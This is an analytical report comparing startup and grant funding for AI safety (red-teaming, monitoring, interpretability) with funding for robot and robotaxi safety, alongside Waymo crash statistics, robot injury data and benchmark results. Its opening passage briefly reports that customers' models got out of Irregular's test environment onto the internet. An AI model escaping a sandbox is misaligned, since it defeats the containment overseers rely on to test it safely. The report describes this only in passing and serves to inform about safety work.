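Irregular tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks and helps build defences before the models are released. Sequoia Capital led its $80 million financing in September 2025. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* puts the startup's revenue in the "millions" and says it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A year later Irregular had 50 employees and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, although the investors had not yet settled the terms.

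Between July and September 2026, several of Irregular's customers disclosed that their models had got out of its test environment and onto the internet. Irregular accepted part of the responsibility and blamed a wrongly configured internet exit. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the publicity had done no damage and that the company's work with the leading laboratories had deepened. Although Irregular's own product had failed, the incidents also showed customers why they might want such a product. Customers would probably be less lenient with a maker of emergency stops if one of its stops failed.

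Other companies have raised large rounds for products that serve both AI laboratories and ordinary businesses. Alice (2026) announced a $140 million round and reported annual recurring revenue close to $100 million and work with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories. Some of that revenue surely comes from its older business, since Alice spent nearly a decade tracking fraud and extremism on social platforms before it applied the data to AI. Gray Swan (2026) announced a $40 million Series A for red-teaming and for software that protects models in use, and reported more than 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026) reports that Sound Ventures led the round for WitnessAI, which monitors and controls companies' use of AI. HiddenLayer raised $100 million and will spend part of it on securing coding agents, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million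 for AI Runtime Security*.

The table adds three companies from New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a deal list from a market-research vendor.

| Company and product | Date | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire: interpretability | April 2025 | $50 million | Narrow |
| LMArena: ranks models by users' preferences | May 2025 | $100 million | Broad |
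| Noma Security: agent security | July 2025 | $100 million | Broad |
| Airia: control of companies' AI use | September 2025 | $100 million | Broad |
| Irregular: cyberattack tests of new models | September 2025 | $80 million | Narrow |
| LMArena | January 2026 | $150 million | Broad |
| WitnessAI: monitoring of AI and agents | January 2026 | $58 million | Broad |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | Narrow |
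| Gray Swan: red-teaming and protection | May 2026 | $40 million | Narrow |
| Alice: testing and monitoring | August 2026 | $140 million | Broad |
| HiddenLayer: agent security | September 2026 | $100 million | Broad |

Funding for two of these companies is a poor measure of investors' interest in safety. LMArena ranks models by which answers people like, and those answers can be unsafe. Airia's $100 million came from its co-founder. Without these two companies, the broad count for 2025 falls from about $846 million to $646 million.

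### Checking the vendor's lists

New Market Pitch, whose count of robotics funding is far lower than its rivals', also tracks funding for companies that devote more than 80 percent of their activity to reducing harms and failures from AI systems. It counts only share sales of at least $300,000 and excludes frontier laboratories and general cybersecurity. It lists 54 rounds worth about $1.43 billion since January 2024. These companies raised $626 million in 25 rounds in 2025, up from $369 million in 20 rounds in 2024.

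A second list from New Market Pitch, *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, has 28 rounds for 2025, worth $544 million, and leaves out Irregular. Only 15 rounds appear on both lists, which together contain 38 different rounds. Adding Goodfire's Series A, which neither list includes, gives the 39 rounds in the broad count of $846 million.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many rounds are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two lists were independent catches, 15 shared rounds would imply a total of about 47 (25 × 28 ÷ 15). But one vendor made both lists and changed its rules between them (the second includes a deepfake detector, for example), so the estimate could be too low or too high. It still suggests that several rounds are missing, not hundreds.

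Including the missing rounds lowers the growth in funding from more than fourfold to about twofold. New Market Pitch reports $439 million in nine rounds in early 2026, against $96 million in four a year earlier. The vendor dates these figures to the end of May, but they match its rounds through April. Adding the second list and Goodfire's Series A brings January through April to ten rounds in each year, worth about $219 million in 2025 and $440 million in 2026.

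The two lists together name 61 companies, and none of the descriptions mentions a robot, vehicle or drone. A one-line description can omit a sideline, and Yrikka AI's "critical AI systems" might include machines, but selling safety for physical AI is clearly not the main business of any of the 61. The vendor's definition would not exclude a company that specialized in it. Antioch, which offers simulated tests for robots, arguably meets the definition but is on neither list, so the vendor was probably searching among software companies.

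The narrow count for 2025 covers Goodfire, Irregular and seven smaller companies that mainly sell red-teaming, such as Promptfoo, Dreadnode and Haize Labs. Together, these companies raised $186 million in nine rounds. Including four small evaluation companies would add about $24 million.

### Grants and public money

Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the safety research on advanced AI that no customer would buy. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose public records list 226 AI-safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million. Smaller funders bring the total to roughly half a billion dollars, though this counts some money twice because it passes through two funders. The total covers policy work and training as well as research. Most of these funders worry above all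 about catastrophes from highly capable AI, and did not set out to prevent injuries from machines such as warehouse robots.

Governments give less. The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, pays for research into making AI systems follow human intent. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications, from which the institute invited 101 full proposals and chose 60. About one application in thirteen succeeded, and the average grant was about £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system where one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

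In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that a second round of Alignment Project grants was due to open. The fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, later listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to make other academic grants.

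Canada supports four projects under the same scheme with $165,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One, by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, concerns failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Engineers who want to show that a humanoid's stop system fails less than once in 136 million hours face the same statistical problem, but Jiang's project is about language models.

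Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to fund safety in the physical world. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to use advanced AI in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper", which would require mathematical guarantees before the AI could act. Part of the programme was for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has moved the focus to cybersecurity and will not go ahead with its planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA has also cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research, and its latest call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

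ARIA's reasons for the change resemble an investor's. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, argued in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Public funders can wait longer for results than venture funds can, but ARIA still chose software over machines.

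Robot makers may also benefit from the tools. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, describes software for checking neural controllers, with power grids as an example. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as a system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a checker confirms that the quantity always decreases, the system must settle. Finding such a function for a neural controller is hard, but a computer can do the search, and checking the result takes much less computation. Such a proof for a humanoid's balance would help close the fail-passive gap, in which a robot that loses power falls over. The programme ends in late 2027.

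Robot safety has also had its own programmes. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, put £33 million into its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme from 2020. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, gave the University of York £12 million from 2018 for the assurance of robots and autonomous systems. That work led to AMLAS, a procedure for machine-learning safety cases. Both programmes are comparable in size to the Alignment Project but began before the recent boom in physical AI. Other grants are hard to total because safety research is often funded from larger budgets for robotics and control engineering.

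### The two fields compared

OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43 percent of all startup funding worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE. Goodfire's $150 million is 0.07 percent of that. A robot-safety startup would need $23 million to take the same share of the $33.4 billion PitchBook counts for robotics and physical AI in those six months. FORT and Antioch together raised that much in 2025.

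The table uses F-Prime's total for robots and vehicles, which runs to September, while the language-model figures stop in June.

| | Language models | Robots, vehicles and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, 2025 | $186 million (9 rounds) | $23 million (2 rounds) |
| Broad count, 2025 | $846 million (39 rounds) | about $223 million |
| Narrow count, 2026 | $198 million | $13 million |
| Broad count, 2026 | $480 million | $283 million |
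| Raised by builders, 2026 | $217 billion | $50.7 billion |
| Narrow share, 2026 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Broad share, 2026 | 0.22% | 0.6% |

On the narrow count, language-model safety received eight times as many dollars as robot safety in 2025 and fifteen times as many in 2026. As a share of the money going to builders in each field, however, language-model safety funding was only about three and a half times as large in 2026. That gap depends on Goodfire's Series B, without which the language-model share drops to 0.02 percent, slightly below the robot share. The robot share is no more stable, because it is based on three companies.

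The broad shares are higher for robots only because they include Exein's device security. Adding the rounds that Alice and HiddenLayer raised after June would bring the language-model total to $720 million, still 0.33 percent of what the two laboratories raised in the first half alone.

Funding for language-model safety also seems to be shrinking as a share of all startup funding. The broad count was 0.19 percent of the $440 billion that startups of all kinds raised in 2025 and 0.09 percent of the $510 billion they raised in the first half of 2026. Part of the fall comes from incomplete data, because the vendor's lists end in April and the 2026 figure includes only one later round, Gray Swan's.

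The numbers of rounds are harder to compare. New Market Pitch searched systematically for software companies, but the robot-safety list is a hand-made collection of known rounds, so comparing 39 rounds with two or three exaggerates the difference. The ratio of safety startups to builders also differs for reasons unrelated to safety. PitchBook recorded 1,009 robotics deals in 2025, while only a handful of companies build the largest language models.

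### Why the comparison is uneven

Language-model safety software suits venture funds better than robot safety controllers because a company can sell it to many customers with few changes. A company that finds a new way to trick a language model can sell the test to every laboratory and to thousands of businesses that use the models. Gray Swan already sells its protection through the data company Snowflake, within software that Snowflake's customers use. Alice's eight laboratories can all use the same collection of attacks. A robot's safety controller has to be installed on each machine, and the buyer has to show that it works with that machine's brakes and stopping distances.

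The buyers differ too. At most large firms, AI security is still added to someone's existing job, according to Stanciuc. A firm without a specialist may be glad to buy a finished product. Car plants have had safety engineers for decades, and those engineers know the standards and can order a certified light curtain directly from its maker.

Startups working on language-model safety have a likely acquirer. OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo in March 2026, eight months after the red-teaming company raised $18.4 million, and then considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire. The deal records include no comparable purchase of a safety-tool company by a robot maker.

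Neither side of the comparison includes safety work done inside the companies that build the models and machines. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of its $65 billion round on safety research, that would be $650 million, over three times what startups in the narrow count raised in the first half of 2026. Startups in both fields therefore compete with their customers' own engineers, but those that sell machine safety also compete with suppliers whose certified products their customers already use.

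## Accident records, exposure and laboratory tests

Robotaxis are the only physical AI machines with a detailed public record of both use and harm. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 182 crashes that injured someone. Injury records for industrial robots are incomplete, and no public source gives the hours people spend near them. Humanoids have almost no record of either use or harm. An analyst can therefore compare safety funding with actual harm only for robotaxis.

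### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, including ones with only minor damage. Waymo divides its reported crashes by its mileage and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
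|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a difference to be statistically reliable.

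Human crashes are harder to count than Waymo's, since drivers don't report all of them. Waymo starts with police reports and state mileage data for passenger cars, then makes two adjustments. The first gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The injury-crash rate for human drivers varies widely by location, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The second, which affects only the first row, allows for NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without it, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 percent to a still large 74 percent.

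The comparison also has to use the same unit for robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi operator counts only its own car's 100 miles, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile for all traffic would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both.

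The counts include crashes regardless of fault. Of Waymo's 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, a category that includes other cars running into the back of a Waymo. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in this category is only 48 percent. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a collision in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, when a fast-moving car hit one Waymo and pushed it into another. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Because the method counts vehicles, this crash could add two to a serious-injury total of about three, even though both Waymos had stopped.

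### Outside checks and federal investigations

Most of the analysis comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into eleven types. Anyone can check the counts by downloading the list of crashes and matching it to NHTSA's public records. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, has praised this openness and hopes that other developers will copy it.

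The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that used insurance claims instead of police reports. A later claims study covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims data are useful support because they can include crashes that nobody reports to the police, but Waymo took part in this work too. Some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete, according to the transport journalist Hawkins.

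Federal investigators have focused on particular behaviours rather than average rates. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents do not raise its crash rate.

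The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, looked at one such case in Austin on 12 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

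Eleven days later a Waymo hit a child who had run out from between cars near a school in Santa Monica. She suffered minor injuries. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, a human-driven car of the same weight would have had more than five times the kinetic energy at impact. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and the NTSB had not finished its investigation as of March.

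### Safety funding per mile and per crash

Waymo's mileage is rising very fast, and by March 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVwire. Its airbag crashes have risen more slowly. Waymo's explanation of its statistics gives an earlier count of 34 in its first 71.1 million miles. Its June 2026 figures imply a total of about 80, so about 46 happened in the next 200.2 million miles. The rate fell by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles.

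None of the safety-tool companies with known funding rounds is described as a robotaxi supplier, so the table uses an assumed amount of safety funding, which doubles from $10 million to $20 million. The mileage and crashes in the first two columns are real. The last column shows what would have happened if the crash rate had stayed the same.

| | First 71.1 million miles | Next 200.2 million miles | Next 200.2 million, no fall in rate |
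|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes | 34 | 46 | 96 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Safety funding (assumed) | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Funding per million miles | $140,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Funding per airbag crash | $290,000 | $430,000 | $210,000 |

When mileage grows 2.8 times and funding doubles, funding per mile falls by 29 percent regardless of the crash rate. Funding per crash rises by nearly half at the actual crash rate, but would fall by 29 percent if the rate had not changed. Funding keeps pace with crashes if the crash rate falls by at least 29 percent.

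Chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall in airbag crashes. Easier streets don't seem to explain it either, because the human benchmark for these crashes barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 per million miles. However, Waymo may have revised how it classifies crashes between the two counts. The harm in an airbag crash can also range from a bruise to a death.

The trend in injury crashes is less clear. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers, reported 0.41 per million miles for the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023, compared with 0.67 today. But that early rate comes from only three crashes, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. The most recent figures suggest improvement. Waymo's totals for March and June 2026 imply about 27 injury crashes in the 51 million miles driven between the two, or roughly 0.5 per million, compared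 with 0.7 before. Rounding in the published totals could move the 27 by about five in either direction.

These ratios also count every robotaxi crash as additional harm. If all the riders would otherwise have gone by car, Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury crashes, and more robotaxi miles would mean less danger on the road. But some riders would have taken a train, and robotaxis drive empty between passengers, so each human-driven mile may be replaced by more than one robotaxi mile. At the reported rates, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. This argument applies only to operators whose cars are as safe as Waymo's, and it does not cover machines that do not replace something dangerous.

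### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Yang and colleagues note that Cruise paid a multi-million-dollar settlement.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since buying Cruise in 2016.

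A settlement of $10 million would be a thousandth of that sum, so nearly all of the investor's loss came from other consequences of the accident, including lost permits and lost time, and from the company's commercial prospects. Robotaxi companies therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent such accidents than the cost of the injury alone would suggest. A measure of expected harm that counts only the victim's injuries omits this incentive.

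The closure had other causes besides the accident. General Motors said it closed Cruise because of the time and money needed to expand and because of growing competition, and it had kept funding Cruise for 14 months after the collision. Regulators also objected to how Cruise had handled information about the accident, which a better sensor would not have changed. The accident did not put investors off robotaxis in general, as Waymo's $5.6 billion round in 2024 shows.

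### Industrial robots

About 4.66 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Deaths are rare by comparison. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of federal records. Most involved a stationary robot that struck the worker.

Injuries are more common and harder to count. American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, when a worker is hospitalised or loses an eye or part of a limb. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, typically crushing or severing fingers, and mobile robots caused 23, typically breaking legs.

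The true number of robot accidents is certainly higher than 77. OSHA estimated in 2016 that employers were failing to report perhaps half or more of all severe injuries. If half of robot accidents went unreported, the total would be about 154, or 19 a year. The federal reports also leave out states that run their own workplace-safety programmes, including California, and a search can miss reports in which the robot is called a machine.

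Even a complete count of accidents would not give an accident rate without a measure of exposure, and the number of installed robots is a poor substitute. A welding arm behind a fence has almost no contact with people until a maintenance worker steps inside, while a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle may pass people all day. If factories replace fenced arms with robots that share the floor with workers, exposure can rise much faster than the number of robots.

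Perlo and colleagues cite several recent reports of more industrial injuries after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots, but do not give counts. Such an increase could come from robots hitting people or from workers straining themselves to keep up with a faster line. Of these, a light curtain can prevent only the collisions, so the reports are weak evidence of demand for safety tools.

### Humanoids

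The market-research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Shipment counts are a poor measure of exposure, because many humanoids go to laboratories, classrooms and stage shows and may spend few hours near the public.

Few incidents are documented, either. Yang and colleagues describe a Unitree H1 that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025, apparently because of a malfunction. Neither that case nor the Figure AI lawsuit includes an injury that could be counted in an injury rate. Companies test most humanoids on their own premises, where a near miss becomes public only if somebody films it or sues.

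A clean record would not show much at this stage either. If humanoids worked beside people for a million hours without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million hours, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.5 would take six million hours without an injury, and the injury records would have to be complete.

### One flaw in many machines

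Accident rates work best when machines fail separately. On 11 May 2026, the Danish company Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its collaborative arms, which can work beside people without a fence. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

The flaw was in the Dashboard Server, which lets other computers send the robot commands over a network. The server passed what it received to the robot's operating system without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker could add their own instruction to the input, and the operating system would run it. The attack needed no password or help from anyone at the factory, which is much of the reason for the high score. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty found the flaw.

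To use the flaw, an attacker had to be able to reach the robot's Dashboard Server, which had to be switched on. Company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet, so the most likely route was through another computer on the factory's network. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and advised customers who could not update immediately to switch the server off or limit which computers could reach it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of no public attacks using the flaw when the company published its notice. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), an advisory issued three days later, lists the software as in use worldwide.

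The score measures how easily someone could take over the controller and what they could do to its data and software. It does not measure the chance of an injury, and Universal Robots does not describe how the flaw could be used to hurt someone. Every arm with the old software has the same weakness, which is a problem for safety statistics.

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robot arms in use, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone in a given year. The fleet injures about one person a year, so injuries soon appear in the accident record. Now suppose instead that the arms never fail separately, but once a century, on average, an attacker exploits a flaw they all share and injures 100 people in a day. The average is still one injury a year, but there is about a 90 percent chance that a ten-year record would show none.

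Connected fleets can have this problem even without an attacker. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe robots that depend on shared AI models and get software updates from the same cloud service, so one bad update could change how every machine behaves. The same connection lets a company repair a fleet quickly, as Waymo tried to do with its cars' behaviour around school buses. Universal Robots' customers, by contrast, each have to make sure their own arms get the new version. Device-security companies such as Exein sell protection against attacks of this kind, so the broad count of safety-related funding may fit this risk better than the narrow one.

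### Laboratory tests of robot-controlling models

Researchers have begun to measure unsafe actions in simulation before the newest robots have worked many hours. They mostly test vision-language-action models, a newer kind of controller that takes goals in plain language. Older tests recorded only whether the robot finished its task, so a robot that slammed a bottle into the side of a shelf before putting it there still passed.

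Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, kept the tasks from two existing benchmarks and added safety checks to the recordings. They ran 18 models on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks, with some models in both groups. Each tabletop model made 200 attempts in each of four sets of tasks. Software then checked up to eight conditions, including these:

- contact force with furniture stays at or below 200 newtons, a limit that takes its cue from the guidance on collaborative robots;
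- the robot does not push objects unrelated to the task more than 5 millimetres;
- an object in transit does not tilt more than 15 degrees, unless the task requires it;
- the arm does not hit itself.

Fifteen of the tabletop models finished more than 90 percent of their tasks on average, yet 18 to 28 percent of their attempts broke at least one safety condition. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of successful attempts broke at least one. More capable models were not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0 percent of its attempts were safe, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B.

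These counts do not distinguish a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500, so Fan and colleagues also score how far an attempt exceeds a limit. For contact force, the score rises from 0 at 200 newtons to a maximum of 1 at 400, which means 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 scores 1. They also used the safety labels to train one model further, which raised its share of safe attempts on one set of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 percent. In a small test on a physical arm, the robot also completed some tasks unsafely.

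*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps between two arms into the tasks in its 66 simulated scenarios. The tests varied the layout, the wording of the instruction and the camera image separately. Changes to the layout or the image made the robots much less safe, while ordinary rewording had less effect. Weaker models tended to fail dangerously rather than stop, and a robot that keeps moving when confused needs more protection around it than one that freezes.

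None of these percentages measures how often robots cause harm in use. The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, and an attempt may count as unsafe only because the robot nudged a salt shaker 6 millimetres. The force limit is a proxy set for the simulator's furniture, and meeting it does not show that a real arm is safe to touch. Neither benchmark includes the light curtains or other runtime safety systems that may stop a working robot before it reaches anyone.

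Estimating injuries from unsafe actions requires numbers that nobody has measured. A robot that performs 500 tasks a day and breaks a safety condition in 20 percent of them does so 100 times a day. If one violation in 100,000 injures someone, the robot causes an injury about every 1,000 days, and if one in a million does, about every 27 years. Finding out which rate is closer would require records of how often people are within reach, how hard the robot hits them and how often another device stops it first.

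## The histories of companies that sell safety for machines

Veo Robotics and FORT Robotics both sold certified equipment that stops a machine before it hurts someone, and each raised about $60 million from investors. Veo sold its assets for $8.7 million in 2024. FORT agreed in August 2026 to go public in a deal that values its existing shares at $500 million. These two companies and six others suggest that how broad a product's market is matters more than whether the product raises output, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

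### Stopping a machine in time

Veo, founded in Massachusetts in 2016, made FreeMove, a system for the large, fast robot arms that normally work behind a fence. Crowe (2024), in *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*, explains how it works. Sensors around the robot's work area capture the whole space in three dimensions. Software picks out the robot, the part it is holding, any people, and the areas hidden from the sensors, then works out every position they could reach next. If a person comes closer than the protective separation distance, FreeMove stops the robot, which can restart once the person has moved away.

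This distance depends on how fast the robot is moving. Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 2 metres per second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds. In that half-second, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.6, so the system must trigger the stop when they are 1.4 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. At 0.5 metres per second, the same brakes stop the arm in 0.1 seconds, and the distance falls to about 0.4 metres. A system that tracks people can therefore slow the arm and let a worker come close, while a fixed light curtain must be placed far enough away for the worst case.

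FreeMove was meant to raise output as well as prevent injuries. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, a worker who enters a fenced cell 30 times and stops the robot for two minutes each time costs the factory an hour of robot time. A tracking system that cut each stop to 20 seconds would reduce the loss to ten minutes, saving about a tenth of the shift. Symbotic (2024), which builds automated warehouses for retailers such as Walmart, gave higher productivity as a reason for buying the technology.

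The testing body TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove to the second-highest grade of ISO 13849. Veo closed a funding round in early 2023, and about 18 months later it sold substantially all its assets to Symbotic for $8.7 million, about 15 cents for every dollar Veo had raised. Veo's three most senior founders went to Symbotic to keep working on FreeMove, which Symbotic planned to build into its own warehouse systems. Neither Crowe nor Symbotic gives a reason for the sale. A plausible explanation is that FreeMove suited only one type of machine and had to be fitted to each work area, while factories could keep using fences at no extra cost.

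FORT Robotics, founded in 2018, grew out of a firm that built robots to clear landmines. Its main products are wireless emergency stops, handheld remote controls and controllers that sit on the machine. The *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* is a stop button that a worker can wear. When pressed, it radios a controller, which halts the machine. Because a radio link can fail, wireless stops of this kind normally also halt the machine when the transmitter's regular signal disappears. FORT's platform is certified to the second-highest of four safety levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

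In its listing announcement, the safety-tool startup FORT Robotics (2026) claimed more than 600 customers in warehousing, farming, construction, mining, defence and other industries. Its customers include Agility Robotics, DoorDash, Google DeepMind and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. No customer accounted for more than 9 percent of FORT's 2025 revenue, according to The Robot Report.

FORT Robotics reported about 12,000 units in use and more than 500 customers in August 2025. Ten months later, FORT Robotics (2026) reported more than 19,000 units. Units grew by nearly 60 percent while customers grew by about 20 percent, so most of the growth came from customers buying more. Both unit counts include every unit FORT has ever deployed, some of which may no longer be working. Revenue rose 62 percent in 2025 and operating expenses rose 19 percent, according to RTTNews' *FORT Robotics To Go Public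 With Newbury Street II Acquisition* (2026).

FORT plans to list by merging with Newbury Street II, a shell company that raised money on the stock market to buy a business. The deal values FORT at $500 million, about eight times what it had raised by August 2025 and about $25,600 for each unit it has deployed, so buyers are paying mainly for future growth. A seed investor who still owned 8.2 percent, as in the earlier example, would have shares worth $41 million. That is ten times the original $4 million, but only 14 percent of the $300 million that a $100 million fund needs to return.

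FORT's listing may bring in much less cash than the $201 million that RTTNews gives as the expected proceeds. About $170 million of that belongs to Newbury's public shareholders, who can ask for their money back before the merger. In October, the investment firm Tiger Global and the investor Mark Cuban's company committed about $20 million more, which brought firm commitments above $50 million, according to Evertiq's *FORT Robotics secures $20 million in additional funding* (2026). If every public shareholder withdrew, FORT would be left with roughly $50 million before costs. The merger had not closed by 23 October.

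FORT has also begun to buy other safety companies. In May 2026 it announced the purchase of Mapless AI, whose technology lets one remote operator supervise several vehicles and includes onboard software that anticipates hazards. Evertiq's *Fort Robotics acquires Mapless AI to advance Trust Platform* (2026) gives no price, so it is unclear whether the sale was a success for Mapless's investors or a rescue.

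Algorized, which has offices in Switzerland and California, makes software that detects people by radio. It uses ultra-wideband, millimetre-wave and Wi-Fi sensors, some of which a site may already have. A person reflects radio waves, and even someone standing still shifts the reflection slightly by breathing. The software detects these small movements on a computer near the machine rather than on a distant server. Unlike a camera, radio works in darkness and dust and can reveal a person behind a stack of boxes.

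Algorized (2026) says the product also predicts what people are about to do, so that robots can avoid unnecessary stops. Its chief executive, Natalya Lopareva, argues that a 100-millisecond delay can decide whether work continues or an emergency stop halts the line. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in that time, so removing the delay lets the robot keep working with people that much closer. But a prediction of intent is harder to certify than a measurement of distance, and Algorized announced no safety certificate with its funding. It demonstrated the product with the robot maker KUKA in January 2026 and said it was supplying car makers and industrial companies in Europe and the United States.

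### Testing before work begins

Safetics, a South Korean company founded in 2020, sells collision simulations that replace a physical safety test for robot arms. A factory that wants to use a collaborative arm without a fence has to show that a collision would not seriously hurt anyone. Factories usually do this by making the arm hit a device that measures force and pressure, and they may have to test again after changing the tool, speed or path. Safetics instead uses a model of the arm's structure and movement to predict how severe a collision would be. It also looks for the settings that give the most output within the safety limits.

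Korean certification bodies use Safetics' software when they assess installations, according to Wowtale, a Korean startup news site. Their acceptance matters more than the number of customers, because a factory gains nothing from a cheaper test that its inspector rejects. Safetics is also tied to its home market until inspectors elsewhere accept the method. In August 2024, while working on a joint project with Universal Robots, it raised about $1.55 million, a small round even for a safety startup.

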